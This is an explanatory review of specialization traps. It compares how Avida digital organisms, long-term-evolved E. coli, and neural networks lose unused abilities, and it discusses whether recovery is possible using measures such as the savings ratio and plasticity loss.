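# Specialization traps: how evolved and trained agents lose abilities they no longer use, and whether they can recover them

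## What it means for an agent to be trapped in a niche

An agent is in a specialization trap when adapting to one niche has left it unable to acquire the abilities another niche requires, or slower to acquire them than a fresh learner. A niche is the set of conditions and rewards to which an agent has adapted. A fresh learner is a comparison agent that starts from the original state or a random one and has not been exposed to the first niche. The agent can be a bacterium, a self-copying computer program or a neural network, and the first sign of a trap is usually a lost ability. In *Adaptation and Specialization in Biological and Digital Organisms*, Ostrowski (2005) let populations of self-copying programs evolve where only one of the logic functions they could perform earned a reward. Many populations lost unrewarded functions, and 7 of 100 lost all of them. These losses alone do not show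 that the programs were trapped, because they might have regained the functions quickly if the rewards had returned.

### Why nothing protects an unused ability

An evolving population changes because copying introduces errors. Most errors that affect reproduction slow it, and the lineages that carry them dwindle. This constant removal of damaged copies preserves working functions. Once a function stops contributing to reproduction, an error that breaks it no longer slows reproduction, so the broken version can spread as easily as the intact one.

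Gradient training, by contrast, runs a batch of examples through the network and computes a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the targets. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that would lower the loss. The loss depends only on the current examples. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) explains that the weights had settled near an optimum for the earlier task, and updates for a new task will probably push them away from it.

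In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that training a network on a new task would do little harm to older ones, because the effects of the many small updates would mostly cancel out. Three years later Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, and then the sums that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the twos, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. Networks that forget one task while learning another can usually learn both if the training data interleave them, so lack of capacity was not the cause. Replay applies the same idea by mixing earlier data into current training.

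Evolving a neural network and training it by gradient descent are similar processes. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proved that mutating a network's weights at random and selecting on the result is equivalent, in the limit of small mutations, to gradient descent with random noise added. Both methods change the network according to its current score, so an ability that contributes nothing to that score survives only by luck or because it shares parts with one that does.

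### Four names, several phenomena

Each field that encountered this problem has its own term for what an agent loses, and the terms differ in meaning. Biologists speak of adaptive decay, which Ostrowski defines as the loss of functions in environments where they are no longer useful. Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp drop in a neural network's performance on earlier tasks, caused by training on a new one. Skill erosion is the slower version, in which an ability declines because current training or selection does not exercise it.

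Loss of plasticity describes what it can still learn. A network has lost plasticity when its ability to learn new things has declined, whether or not it remembers the old ones. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a formula. Take a network that has been through a series of tasks, train it on one more with a fixed optimizer and budget, and record its final loss. Then give a network with random weights the same training on that last task. The loss of plasticity is

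C = loss of the experienced network − loss of the network that started from random weights,

so a positive C means that experience has made the network a worse learner. Catastrophic forgetting does not enter into it. A network could remember everything and still score badly on C, or forget everything and score well.

Overtraining is the newest of the four names. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) uses "catastrophic overtraining" for the finding that longer pre-training can make a language model harder to adapt. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) regards this as loss of plasticity under another name. That is mostly fair, but Springer and colleagues also count the damage from simple perturbations to an overtrained model's weights, which involve no learning.

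### Four conditions of a missing ability

When an agent fails a test it used to pass, the ability may be in any of four conditions, and the test score does not show which.

A lost ability may be suppressed, meaning that it no longer appears in behaviour but the internal machinery behind it remains. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from an artificial grammar with four levels of rules, then continued training with half of the rules deleted. The deleted rules soon fell from about half of those the network used when generating sequences to almost none. Yet when the researchers replaced a kept rule in the input with a deleted synonym, the network's internal representation barely changed, and it still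 predicted the continuation correctly.

The ability may instead be damaged but quickly relearned. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, repeated the arithmetic experiment and then retrained the network on the ones, where its accuracy had dropped to 12.5%. Accuracy on the ones rose to 86.3% after three passes through a mixed set of ones and threes, and to 97.5% after five. The network took longer to learn the threes, which it had never seen, so its weights must have retained some of what it had learned about the ones.

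An agent may lose an unused ability completely, so that relearning it takes as long as learning it did. French describes rats that learned to press a lever for food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They returned to 40 seconds no faster than they had switched to 8, which French takes as a sign that learning the second interval had erased the first. Rats that had learned both intervals together before training on one at a time switched back rapidly.

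In the last condition, the only one that is strictly a trap, relearning is slower than it would be for a fresh learner, or fails altogether. The grammar experiment reached this condition too. Luo and colleagues took networks from successive points in the narrow training, retrained them on the full grammar, and compared each with the same network trained from random weights. Networks from the early points relearned the deleted rules of the upper three levels much faster than the random network learned them. The network from the latest point kept this advantage only at the top level, and took longer than the random network at the lower three. The only difference between the early and late networks was the amount of narrow training. The comparison rests on a single run of a small model, so it is better evidence that further narrow training can turn a recoverable loss into a trap than that it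 usually does.

The fine-tuned network relearned the bottom level of the grammar more slowly than a random network learned it from scratch. This was true at every starting point, including those where the representation of that level was intact, because a random network learns the level in very few steps while the fine-tuned one first has to undo the suppression. An ability can therefore be both suppressed and, by the strict test, trapped, though the delay in such a case may be trivial.

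### The savings ratio

We use the savings ratio to assess all the cases that follow. It is the amount of training a fresh learner needs to reach a given score, divided by the amount the specialized agent needs to reach the same score.

savings ratio = training needed by the fresh learner ÷ training needed by the specialized agent

Suppose a fresh learner needs 1,000 steps to reach a given score. A specialized agent that reaches it in 100 steps has a savings ratio of 10, and its history has helped it. An agent that also needs 1,000 steps has a ratio of 1, and for practical purposes its old ability has left no trace. One that needs 2,000 has a ratio of 0.5 and is trapped. If an agent never reaches the score, its ratio is zero. The savings ratio compares how much training agents need to reach the same score, whereas Klein and colleagues' formula compares their scores after equal training.

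The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who measured memory by how much faster people relearned what they could no longer recall. Hetherington and Seidenberg applied it to neural networks. In *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021) trained networks to tell apart two classes of image, then two others, then the first two again. They compared four optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. On handwritten digits, RMSProp kept by far the most accuracy on the first task, but plain gradient descent relearned it fastest. On pictures of clothing, accuracy on the first task fell below 0.1% under every optimizer, but relearning speed still revealed differences between them.

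Ashley and colleagues divided the length of first learning by the length of relearning. Their networks learned that task first, starting from random weights, so the first learning also shows how long a fresh learner takes, and the result is a true savings ratio. Many other studies have no fresh learner for comparison, and some compare an agent with its own past instead. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, for example, trained models on a repeating cycle of languages and after each cycle measured how efficiently they learned Vietnamese, relative to the same model after its first cycle. A rising curve shows that the model is getting worse at learning, but not that it has become worse than a fresh model, since the first few languages may have given it a large head start.

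Other studies compare old and new material inside the same agent. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught invented facts to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, let further training partly overwrite them, and found that restoring a fact took about 18% fewer updates than teaching a new one, a new-to-old ratio of roughly 1.2. But the same model learned both the old and the new facts. If the intervening training had slowed its learning in general, both would have taken more updates, and the ratio would not have revealed the slowdown. Hetherington and Seidenberg's experiment with the threes has the same limitation. These designs are good at detecting traces of an old memory but nearly useless for detecting a trap.

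Even with a proper fresh learner, the ratio depends on which learner is chosen and on the target score. For a language model, the fresh learner could be the original pre-trained model or a network with random weights. The pre-trained model is the natural comparison for a new skill. But if it already had the skill, it needs no training, so only the random network gives a usable ratio. The target score matters because an agent can reach a mediocre score quickly and still take a long time to reach a good one.

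### Two routes to loss

Biologists explain the decay of unused functions in two ways. Under antagonistic pleiotropy, a change that helps in the current environment damages performance in another. This may happen because the functions needed in each environment share genes, or because maintaining an unused function takes energy that the organism could use to reproduce. Under mutation accumulation, the unused function decays because selection no longer removes mutations that damage it. Either process could explain the loss of eyes in animals that live in the dark. Darwin suggested that eyes are a liability to burrowing rodents because they get infected, in which case selection favours losing them. Alternatively, selection may just have stopped removing mutations that damage eyes once the animals lived in darkness.

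Ostrowski distinguished antagonistic pleiotropy from mutation accumulation by tracing each evolved program's ancestry to the mutation that broke a function and checking how that mutation affected the program's reproduction at the time. The loss counts as antagonistic pleiotropy if the mutation helped, and as mutation accumulation if it was neutral or harmful. The evidence is usually less direct in living populations. Cooper (2014) suggests in *The Origins of Specialization* that losses from antagonistic pleiotropy should come early, while adaptation is fastest, and should recur across separate populations. Mutation accumulation is slow and haphazard, and it speeds up when the mutation rate rises. Hitchhiking is a hybrid of the two, in which a mutation that breaks an unused function spreads because it is in the same genome as a useful mutation.

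A population can become trapped in a niche even without a trade-off between performing well there and performing well elsewhere. *Asymmetric Evolvability Leads to Specialization without Trade-Offs* reports simulations in which adaptation to a common environment interfered with adaptation to a rarer but otherwise equal one, most strongly where recombination was low. In these simulations, relaxed selection alone could effectively trap a population in the worse niche.

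Both routes have a counterpart in a trained network. Antagonistic pleiotropy corresponds to interference from new updates, which improve performance on the new task by changing weights that the old task also depends on. Mutation accumulation corresponds to undirected drift of the weights. Each update contains some noise because each batch of data is a random sample, and when a weight doesn't affect performance on the current task, nothing corrects the resulting error.

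Luo and colleagues could tell the two apart by changing the learning rate η. They used the Adam optimizer, which makes every update about η in size, however large the gradient is. If the updates keep pointing the same way, a weight travels a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their signs fluctuate at random, it travels only about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a fixed distance is therefore proportional to 1/η under a steady push and to 1/η² under noise, so tripling the learning rate should make the first process three times faster and the second nine times faster. Across three learning rates, the suppression of deleted rules sped up as expected under a steady push, while the loss of their internal representations sped up as expected under noise. The researchers also changed the loss function so that it stopped penalizing a deleted rule once the rule had become improbable enough.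 Suppression then levelled off, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before.

The analogy is loose in several places. A broken gene has to spread through a population, and intact copies survive in other individuals until it does, whereas a network has one set of weights and every update takes effect at once. Whitelam and colleagues' proof covers small changes to weights, but a single mutation in a program can delete a function outright. Interference is also not always a side effect. In the grammar experiment, the new data directly penalized the network for assigning any probability to the deleted rules, while Ostrowski's programs lost nothing but time by performing a function that was no longer rewarded. Weight decay, a common training setting that steadily shrinks all weights towards zero, fits neither route neatly. Luo and colleagues found that it can make unused representations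 disappear sooner. It penalizes every weight, and the current task offsets that penalty only for the weights it uses, so weight decay looks less like random mutation than like the energy used by an idle organ, which biologists classify under antagonistic pleiotropy.

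## Digital organisms and bacteria that lost functions they no longer needed

### How Avida works

The self-copying programs in Ostrowski's experiment ran in Avida, a software platform for studying evolution. Each program, or digital organism, has a genome and a virtual processor. The genome is a list of simple instructions of 26 kinds, which the processor normally executes from top to bottom. A loop in the genome copies it one instruction at a time. When the copy is complete, the program divides in two, and the offspring replaces a random member of the population of 3,600. Programs that copy themselves faster therefore leave more descendants.

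The experimenter sets the rate of copying errors. In Ostrowski's main experiment, each copy had on average 0.08 substitutions of one instruction for another, 0.01 insertions and 0.01 deletions. A few of these errors speed up replication, either by making copying more efficient or by getting the program extra processor time, which Avida gives to programs that compute logic functions on binary numbers from their environment. Executing instructions takes processor time, so a function speeds up replication only if it brings the program more processor time than it takes to compute.

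Ostrowski used nine logic functions. Avida has a single instruction for logic, NAND, which compares two binary numbers and returns a 0 wherever both have a 1, and a 1 everywhere else. Programs must build every other function by combining NANDs with instructions that move and store numbers. The hardest of the nine is EQU, short for "equals", which returns a 1 wherever its two inputs match and a 0 elsewhere, so 0101 and 0011 give 1001. Computing it takes at least 19 instructions, including five NANDs. In earlier work, Richard Lenski and colleagues found that EQU evolved only if simpler functions also earned rewards, because those functions served as its building blocks.

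### A hundred populations with one rewarded function

Ostrowski ran the experiment with Lenski and Charles Ofria, and they published it in 2007. In the first of its two stages, populations descended from a handwritten program that could copy itself but compute nothing, and all nine functions earned rewards. After 100,000 updates (programs execute an average of 30 instructions each per update), Ostrowski took the most common program from each of ten populations. These ten generalists could perform six to nine of the functions, and each performed EQU exactly once in its life cycle. Their genomes ranged from 59 to 124 instructions.

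In the second stage, each generalist founded ten new populations in which only EQU earned a reward. A program was now rewarded every time it computed EQU, whereas previously each function had been rewarded only once per life cycle. After another 100,000 updates, all 100 populations replicated faster in this environment than their ancestors, and most computed EQU tens or hundreds of times per life cycle. On average, each ancestor's descendants had lost some of their other functions. But only 7 populations kept nothing except EQU, and populations that lost more functions did not tend to perform EQU more often. The descendants of Ancestor 3 kept an unusually wide range of functions and had the second-highest EQU counts of the ten groups.

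To find out why functions disappeared, Ostrowski checked whether each mutation that removed one was beneficial to the program when it occurred. Beneficial and non-beneficial mutations do not become established equally often, so Ostrowski compared the mutations that removed a function with all the other mutations in the same ancestry. Among the descendants of Ancestor 3, 20 of the 28 mutations that removed a function were beneficial (71%), compared with 496 of the 1,340 others (37%). The difference was in the same direction for eight of the ten ancestors, and was statistically significant for seven of those eight.

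Across all ten ancestors, 167 of the 470 mutations that removed a function were beneficial (36%), compared with 3,274 of the 13,718 other mutations (24%). At the 24% rate, about 112 of the 470 would have been beneficial, so there were about 55 more than expected. This excess is good evidence that antagonistic pleiotropy contributed to the losses. The remaining 303 mutations (64%) brought no benefit and are better described as mutation accumulation. Ostrowski's method probably undercounts the beneficial losses slightly, because it counted only the last loss when a program lost the same function more than once, and late mutations are less likely to be beneficial than early ones. The test also does not distinguish losses that helped by removing an obstacle to better EQU performance from those that helped by saving processor time spent on a useless computation.

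Ostrowski then repeated the experiment with mutation rates three times higher and ten times lower, adjusting the length of the runs to keep the total supply of mutations the same. Populations established an average of about 4.6 or 4.7 function-removing mutations at every rate, but the share that were beneficial fell from 41% at the lowest rate to 36% at the original rate and 30% at the highest. A high mutation rate makes it harder for beneficial mutations to spread because they more often arise alongside harmful ones or compete with beneficial mutations in other lineages.

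### Shared code as protection

Some useless functions survived in many populations. All ten populations descended from Ancestor 1 kept OR, which returns a 1 wherever at least one input has a 1, and all ten from Ancestor 3 kept both OR and AND. Ostrowski also ran ten more populations from Ancestor 3 in an environment that rewarded no functions, not even EQU. Every one of these populations lost every function, which ruled out the possibility that the useless functions had survived only because mutations had not had time to destroy them.

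The way the ancestors' genomes encoded the functions explained which ones survived. Ostrowski replaced each instruction in turn with a blank one and recorded which functions stopped working. In Ancestor 1, EQU needed every instruction that OR needed, so any single substitution that broke OR would also have broken EQU, and selection would have removed that substitution. Most of the ancestor's other functions depended on some instructions that EQU did not need, and most populations lost those functions. Across all ten ancestors, a function was most likely to survive if it had no unshared instructions, and its chance of survival dropped steeply as the number of unshared instructions rose.

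Such overlaps arise because programs often reuse the result of one computation as an input to another. The simple functions that became part of EQU depended on the order in which they evolved, so the protected functions differed between ancestors. Because of this overlap, organisms also performed the protected functions more often as EQU improved. One descendant of Ancestor 1 computed EQU 361 times per life cycle and OR 91 times, although it received no reward for OR.

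Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015), in *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, tested how strong this protection was. They ran 100 populations in each of several environments, and in some, performing a function reduced a program's processor time instead of increasing it. Among populations descended from Ancestor 1 and rewarded for EQU, only 3 lost OR when it was useless, but all 100 lost it when it was penalized. The figures for Ancestor 3 were 2 and 100. Programs could therefore separate the two functions, but they seldom did so unless OR was penalized.

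Rewarding a complex function can preserve the simple functions it contains, but rewarding a simple function does not protect the remaining parts of a complex one. When only OR earned a reward, EQU disappeared from all 100 populations of both ancestors. OR used only a subset of the instructions that EQU needed, so a mutation could break EQU and leave OR intact.

Descendants of Ancestor 3 lost AND less readily. Even when AND carried a penalty, only 47 of 100 populations lost it, and Ostrowski and colleagues could measure the effects of the mutations responsible in 46 of them. All 46 losses were beneficial under the penalty, but in an environment where AND was simply useless, 32 would have been harmful, 9 neutral and 5 beneficial. In 27 of the 46 populations, AND disappeared when two or more mutations occurred in a single copying event, about 12 times as often as chance would predict. This suggests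 that in many cases none of the mutations was helpful alone.

Populations that were penalized for computing AND ended up computing EQU 343 times per life cycle on average, compared with 261 times for populations that were not. When the researchers moved programs from the penalized populations into the environment that rewarded EQU and ignored AND, they also had higher fitness than the programs that had evolved there. Shared code had preserved AND, but it had also kept many populations from finding a better way to compute EQU, because the first step towards it would have made them worse.

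### Twelve lines of bacteria on glucose

In 1988 Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain and began growing them on glucose. This Long-Term Evolution Experiment is still running. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that it restarted at Michigan State University in September 2025, at 82,000 generations, after 7,000 generations in Texas. Each day researchers move a hundredth of every culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria regrow through about 6.6 generations. Glucose is the only carbon source in the medium that the ancestor could use, so the regime is roughly comparable to rewarding EQU alone. Researchers can revive frozen bacteria from earlier generations and compare them with their descendants.

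Adaptation to glucose at first made the bacteria better at using other foods too. Ostrowski tested 27 strains that had evolved on glucose just long enough to acquire a first beneficial mutation. Most of these mutations also had effects on other resources, which were generally positive for growth. Cooper describes a similar pattern over the first 2,000 generations, when the lines gained fitness in other environments more often than they lost it. The best-studied strain from that period carried five beneficial mutations, and a screen of its respiration on many substrates found 171 relative gains and 32 losses.

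Losses became more apparent later, and in 2000 Cooper and Lenski attributed them mainly to trade-offs. *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli* (Cooper, 2000) contains the full argument. Cooper used commercial Biolog plates to test which carbon sources the bacteria could use. Each well contains a different source and a dye that changes colour as the cells respire. Of the 95 sources, 64 gave usable readings. The 12 lines as a group had declined on nine of these by generation 2,000 and on 16 by generation 10,000, with no further increase by generation 20,000.

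The timing and pattern of the losses suggested antagonistic pleiotropy. Most losses came early, when the bacteria were adapting fastest, and the same functions declined in separate populations. Neutral mutations were too rare to explain this. They become established in a population at the rate they arise in a single genome, regardless of population size. The ancestral strain acquired about one mutation per thousand genomes per generation, so each population could expect at most about ten neutral mutations in 10,000 generations, scattered across the genome. Such a small number of random mutations would be unlikely to damage the same functions in several populations.

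Three of the lines acquired defects in DNA repair that raised their mutation rates about a hundredfold for most of the 20,000 generations. If mutation accumulation were the main cause of the losses, these "mutator" lines should have lost far more functions than the rest, but Cooper found no significant difference. The clearest case of a trade-off was ribose, a sugar that all 12 lines lost the ability to use within 2,000 generations. The responsible mutations deleted part of the ribose genes, and strains that carried only such a deletion grew slightly better on glucose. But mutation pressure also contributed to this loss, because the deletions occurred at an unusually high rate, and they probably spread partly by hitchhiking with more beneficial mutations.

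### Growth rates and a different answer

Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, first repeated the Biolog assay, this time on bacteria from generations 20,000 and 50,000. They found the same broad declines, but two results showed that something was wrong with the measurements. Scores also fell on glucose, the one food to which the bacteria had certainly adapted, and a strain that had evolved to eat citrate, another ingredient of the medium, scored no higher on citrate than strains that could not eat it.

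Leiby and Marx therefore measured how fast the bacteria grew on each carbon source in shaken plates, using almost the same medium as in the evolution experiment. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and carbon source, bacteria that had respired in the Biolog plates did not grow at all. Even with such contradictions excluded, respiration explained only 18% of the variation in growth rate. Leiby and Marx suspected that the evolved bacteria had become worse at changing the dye's colour in the assay, whatever the carbon source.

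The growth rates showed a different pattern, which is clearest when the mutators are counted separately. The table shows how many combinations of strain and substrate had a higher or lower growth rate than the ancestor.

| Generation | Strains | Faster than ancestor | Slower than ancestor | Share slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Ordinary mutation rate | 118 | 58 | 33% |
| 20,000 | Mutators | 47 | 41 | 47% |
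| 50,000 | Ordinary mutation rate | 80 | 52 | 39% |
| 50,000 | Mutators | 39 | 115 | 75% |

At generation 20,000, gains in growth on alternative foods outnumbered losses in both the mutator lines and the lines with an ordinary mutation rate. By generation 50,000, half of the 12 lines had become mutators, and the losses were concentrated in those lines. Five of the seven mutator strains that Leiby and Marx tested grew more slowly than the ancestor, or not at all, on almost every alternative food. One of the other two had become a mutator late, and the other had adapted to feed on the remains of dead cells. The strains with an ordinary mutation rate still showed more gains than losses after about two decades on glucose. Leiby and Marx concluded that mutation accumulation had caused most of the specialization.

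Random changes to a protein tend to make it less stable, and cooling can offset the damage. Mutators, the strains with defective DNA repair, usually did better relative to the ancestor at 30°C than at 37°C by generation 50,000, even though they had evolved at 37°C. The other strains showed no such tendency. Mutators that had stopped growing on a substrate at 37°C grew on it again at 30°C in 35 of 61 cases, compared with 6 of 23 in the other strains. Mutators from generation 20,000 were not especially sensitive to temperature, so the repair defect itself could not explain the later sensitivity. In many cases where a mutator seemed to have lost the ability to grow on a substrate, it therefore still had enough of the machinery to do so at the lower temperature.

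### How the assay and the length of the experiment changed the answer

*The problem of mediocre generalists*, a 2020 review of specialization in pathogens, attributes the reversal mainly to the extra 30,000 generations, since the effect of mutation rate had not been apparent at the earlier point. The extra time explains part of the reversal, because damage took time to build up in the mutators, whose share of losses rose from 47% to 75%. But growth rates at generation 20,000 did not show the widespread losses that Cooper saw at that same generation, so the change of assay explains why those losses disappeared.

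The faulty assay could produce results that pass all three tests for antagonistic pleiotropy. If the evolved bacteria all became worse at changing the colour of a dye, every line would show declines on many foods at once, and mutators would look much like the rest. Cooper expected both patterns from trade-offs. A trade-off should also cause an early decline, and readings on glucose were as low at generation 20,000 as at 50,000, which suggests that this decline came early too.

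In a commentary published alongside the new results, Cooper accepted that respiration was a poor stand-in for fitness and that mutation accumulation was turning the mutators into specialists. Cooper still thought trade-offs were among the causes, though fewer of them than before. The growth data are consistent with this, since ribose remains a good example of a trade-off and many lines also grew worse on maltose. Leiby and Marx acknowledge that trade-offs need not recur across lines if different mutations produce them, and that only inserting single mutations into a clean strain can show which kind of loss each one causes.

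Neutral decay may not explain all of the excess losses in the mutators. According to *Idiosyncratic Purifying Selection on Metabolic Enzymes in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, mutator lines tend to adapt faster than the others. They may have acquired more beneficial mutations with harmful side effects, as well as more neutral ones. The temperature results make neutral decay the likelier cause of most of the damage, but comparing mutation rates does not completely separate its effects from those of beneficial mutations.

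Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues (2023), in *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*, found that bacteria that grow faster on glucose take longer to start using acetate once the glucose runs out. Measuring only steady growth on acetate would miss this delay. Leiby and Marx also mostly tested one strain per population, which may not represent the whole population. Donofrio, Blasius and colleagues (2026) found in a study of antibiotic susceptibility that strains from the same population can differ considerably.

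The bacteria may still use abilities that seem unnecessary given the medium's ingredients, because glucose was not always their only food. They excrete acetate, and growth on acetate was the most widespread improvement by generation 20,000. In the line that evolved to eat citrate, the citrate eaters release succinate, fumarate and malate. Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023) report in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* that both the citrate eaters and the other bacteria in that population evolved to feed on these by-products, so an environment that began with one limiting resource came to have at least five.

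Mutation rates help reconcile the results from bacteria and digital organisms. The original *E. coli* strain acquired about 0.001 mutations per genome per generation and the mutators up to 0.06, while Ostrowski's programs acquired 0.1 in the main experiment. The programs were closer to the mutators, and most losses in both seem to have brought no benefit. When Ostrowski lowered the mutation rate, beneficial mutations caused a larger share of the programs' losses. If the same holds for bacteria, trade-offs should account for a larger share of the few losses in the lines with an ordinary mutation rate.

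### Shared machinery in bacteria

Code shared between functions was harder to identify in bacteria than in digital organisms. Leiby and Marx expected the bacteria to lose the ability to use foods whose metabolism differs most from that of glucose, because those foods require more enzymes that glucose does not. They used a computer model of *E. coli* metabolism to calculate which reactions each food needs, and estimated how much DNA encodes the reactions that glucose does not need. Neither the difference in metabolism nor the amount of unshared DNA predicted the changes in growth. This may be because the model covers enzymes but not the genes that regulate them, and some of the important mutations in these lines affect regulation.

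Growth without oxygen, which the bacteria had not needed in the shaken, aerated flasks, is a better parallel. Grant's *Deconstructing the Correlated Nature of Ancient and Emergent Traits* found that this ability had survived and even improved after 50,000 generations, and attributed its survival to old links between metabolism with and without oxygen. In *Maintenance of Metabolic Plasticity despite Relaxed Selection* (2021), Grant, Maddamsetti and Lenski found that genes used only without oxygen showed clear signs of relaxed selection, yet the evolved bacteria competed no worse against their ancestor in an oxygen-free environment. As with OR and AND in Avida, the unused ability seems to have survived because it depends on parts that remained in use.

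### Evolving in a new direction after glucose

Long adaptation to glucose changed how the bacteria responded to new mutations. In *The evolution of robustness and fragility during long-term bacterial adaptation* (2025), Chihoub, Pintard and colleagues studied the effects of mutations in the enzyme that transcribes DNA, using bacteria from different points in the first 15,000 generations. Better-adapted bacteria were less sensitive to the mutations' main effects on fitness, whether good or bad, but had more severe and more widespread side effects on other traits. In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce disrupted genes throughout the genomes of ancestral and evolved strains and found that the set of essential genes changed in parallel across the lines.

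These shifts do not necessarily make it harder to evolve in another direction. On glucose the bacteria had become better competitors but had a lower yield, producing fewer cells from the same amount of food. In *Evolution with private resources reverses some changes from long-term evolution with public resources* (2021), Van Raay, Stolyar and colleagues took strains from a lineage spanning 60,000 generations and grew them in droplets in oil, where cells no longer shared their food with competitors and selection favoured a higher yield. How long a strain had evolved on shared glucose did not affect its ability to evolve back towards a higher yield. The strains often did so through new mutations in the glucose uptake system, without undoing the ones that had lowered the yield.

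Resistance to antibiotics was harder to recover. In *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (2019), Lamrabet, Martin and colleagues reported that the bacteria had become more susceptible to most of 15 antibiotics, none of which they had met during the experiment. Most of the change came in the first 2,000 generations. In *Historical contingency in the evolution of antibiotic resistance after decades of relaxed selection* (2019), Card, LaBar and colleagues exposed evolved strains and their ancestor to antibiotics and compared how much resistance each could evolve. The ancestor serves as the fresh learner. The evolved strains did not generally catch up with it, and some had a reduced capacity to evolve resistance, which meets the definition of a specialization trap. The experiment compared levels of resistance, so it does not yield a savings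 ratio. The researchers also tested strains from successive generations of one population against tetracycline and found that the constraint had arisen early in its history.

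## Digital organisms whose lost function became useful again

The programs in Ostrowski's experiment had no chance to regain their lost functions, because the rewards for those functions never returned. Biologists have long doubted that evolution can undo such losses. Dollo's law, named after the palaeontologist Louis Dollo, holds that a complex trait, once lost, does not return in the same form. According to National Geographic's *Recoil from Dollo's Law*, Dollo made this claim in 1893, reasoning that evolution is very unlikely to retrace all the steps that produced the trait.

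### The argument from improbability

Biologists now usually read the law as a statement about probability, according to Carleton University's *backpedalling on backwards evolution*. If rebuilding a trait took ten particular mutations, each with a one-in-ten chance of occurring, the chance of getting all ten would be one in ten billion. The mutations may also have to happen in a workable order. Red morning glories make their pigment with the same genes and raw materials their ancestors used to make blue pigment, which makes the blue pathway especially hard to restore. The number of steps also grows with time, because unused genes accumulate mutations until most become pseudogenes, which no longer work, according to National Geographic.

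This argument applies to only one way of regaining a lost trait. If many different genomes could produce the same trait, one of them may well evolve even though each is very unlikely. A lineage may also get a working copy of the lost genes from another species. Genes to Genomes, the blog of the Genetics Society of America, describes a case that Max Haase and colleagues documented in 2021. A few yeast species can feed on the sugar galactose, although most of their close relatives lost that ability tens of millions of years ago. Their galactose genes closely resemble those of a distantly related group of yeasts. At least four species appear to have acquired the genes from that group by horizontal gene transfer, in which DNA passes between organisms that are not parent and offspring.

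Conditions for regaining the ability were unusually favourable. The genes lie close together, so they can move as a unit, and they respond to regulators that many yeasts share. They also give a yeast a clear advantage wherever galactose is plentiful. Still, most relatives of the four species never regained the ability. The four species violate Dollo's law, but they obtained copies of the lost genes that other species had kept. Since they did not rebuild the genes, the argument from improbability still holds.

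### A famine in Avida

Programs in Avida reproduce asexually, so a lineage that has lost a function can regain it only through mutation. In *Exploring Mass Extinction and Recovery in Communities of Digital Organisms*, Yedid (2007) measured how often lineages regain EQU, the hardest of the nine logic functions. Yedid, Ofria and Lenski published the work in 2008.

In this version of Avida, each function consumed its own limited resource, and performing it released by-products that harder functions used as resources. This created a food web with four levels, with NOT and NAND at the bottom and EQU at the top. Yedid let 100 communities evolve for 100,000 updates, cut the inflow of resources to a hundredth for 5,000 updates, and then restored it for another 100,000. A final stage without mutation left only the types of program that could coexist, and Yedid checked which of these performed EQU.

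Programs still earned a reward for performing EQU during the famine, but little of its resource remained, and programs that copied themselves quickly had an advantage over those that spent time on difficult computations. NOT and NAND survived in almost every community, and OR survived in 61 of the 100. Only 8 of the 87 communities that had evolved EQU still had it when resources returned.

Of the 79 communities that lost EQU, 52 evolved it again and 26 did not. Yedid excluded the remaining one, in which EQU returned but disappeared before the final check. Another 13 communities had not evolved EQU before the famine, and three of them evolved it during or after the famine. EQU therefore appeared in 67% of the communities that had lost it but in only 23% of those that had not evolved it before the famine, a statistically significant difference.

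Avida's ancestry records show that leftover EQU code cannot be the main reason for this difference. In 31 of the 52 communities where EQU returned, the programs that performed it after the famine came from a lineage that had never performed it before. In ten others, the lineage had performed EQU but lost it before the famine began. In only 11 did the lineage lose EQU during the famine and then regain it. Dollo's law therefore concerns only the 21 recoveries in which a lineage regained a function it had lost. The communities that had EQU before the famine probably shared some other feature that made it easier to evolve, but Yedid could not identify one. Even the share of programs that performed EQU just before the famine was similar, at 21% in communities where EQU returned and 18% where it did not.

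### Restarting evolution from the survivors

The survivors in the 26 communities where EQU did not return may have become unable to evolve it, or they may have been able to but happened not to. In 13 of these communities, some descendants of the original EQU performers were still alive at the end of the famine, although none could still perform EQU. Yedid took the most abundant of these descendants from each community and used it to found 20 new populations, called replays, which had 100,000 updates to evolve EQU. Yedid did the same with survivors from communities where EQU had returned.

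| Fate of EQU in the original community | Founders | Replays that evolved EQU | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned in a lineage that lost it during the famine | 11 | 167 of 220 | 76% |
| Returned in a lineage that lost it before the famine | 10 | 129 of 200 | 65% |
| Appeared in a lineage that had never had it | 11 | 148 of 220 | 67% |
| Did not return | 13 | 180 of 260 | 69% |

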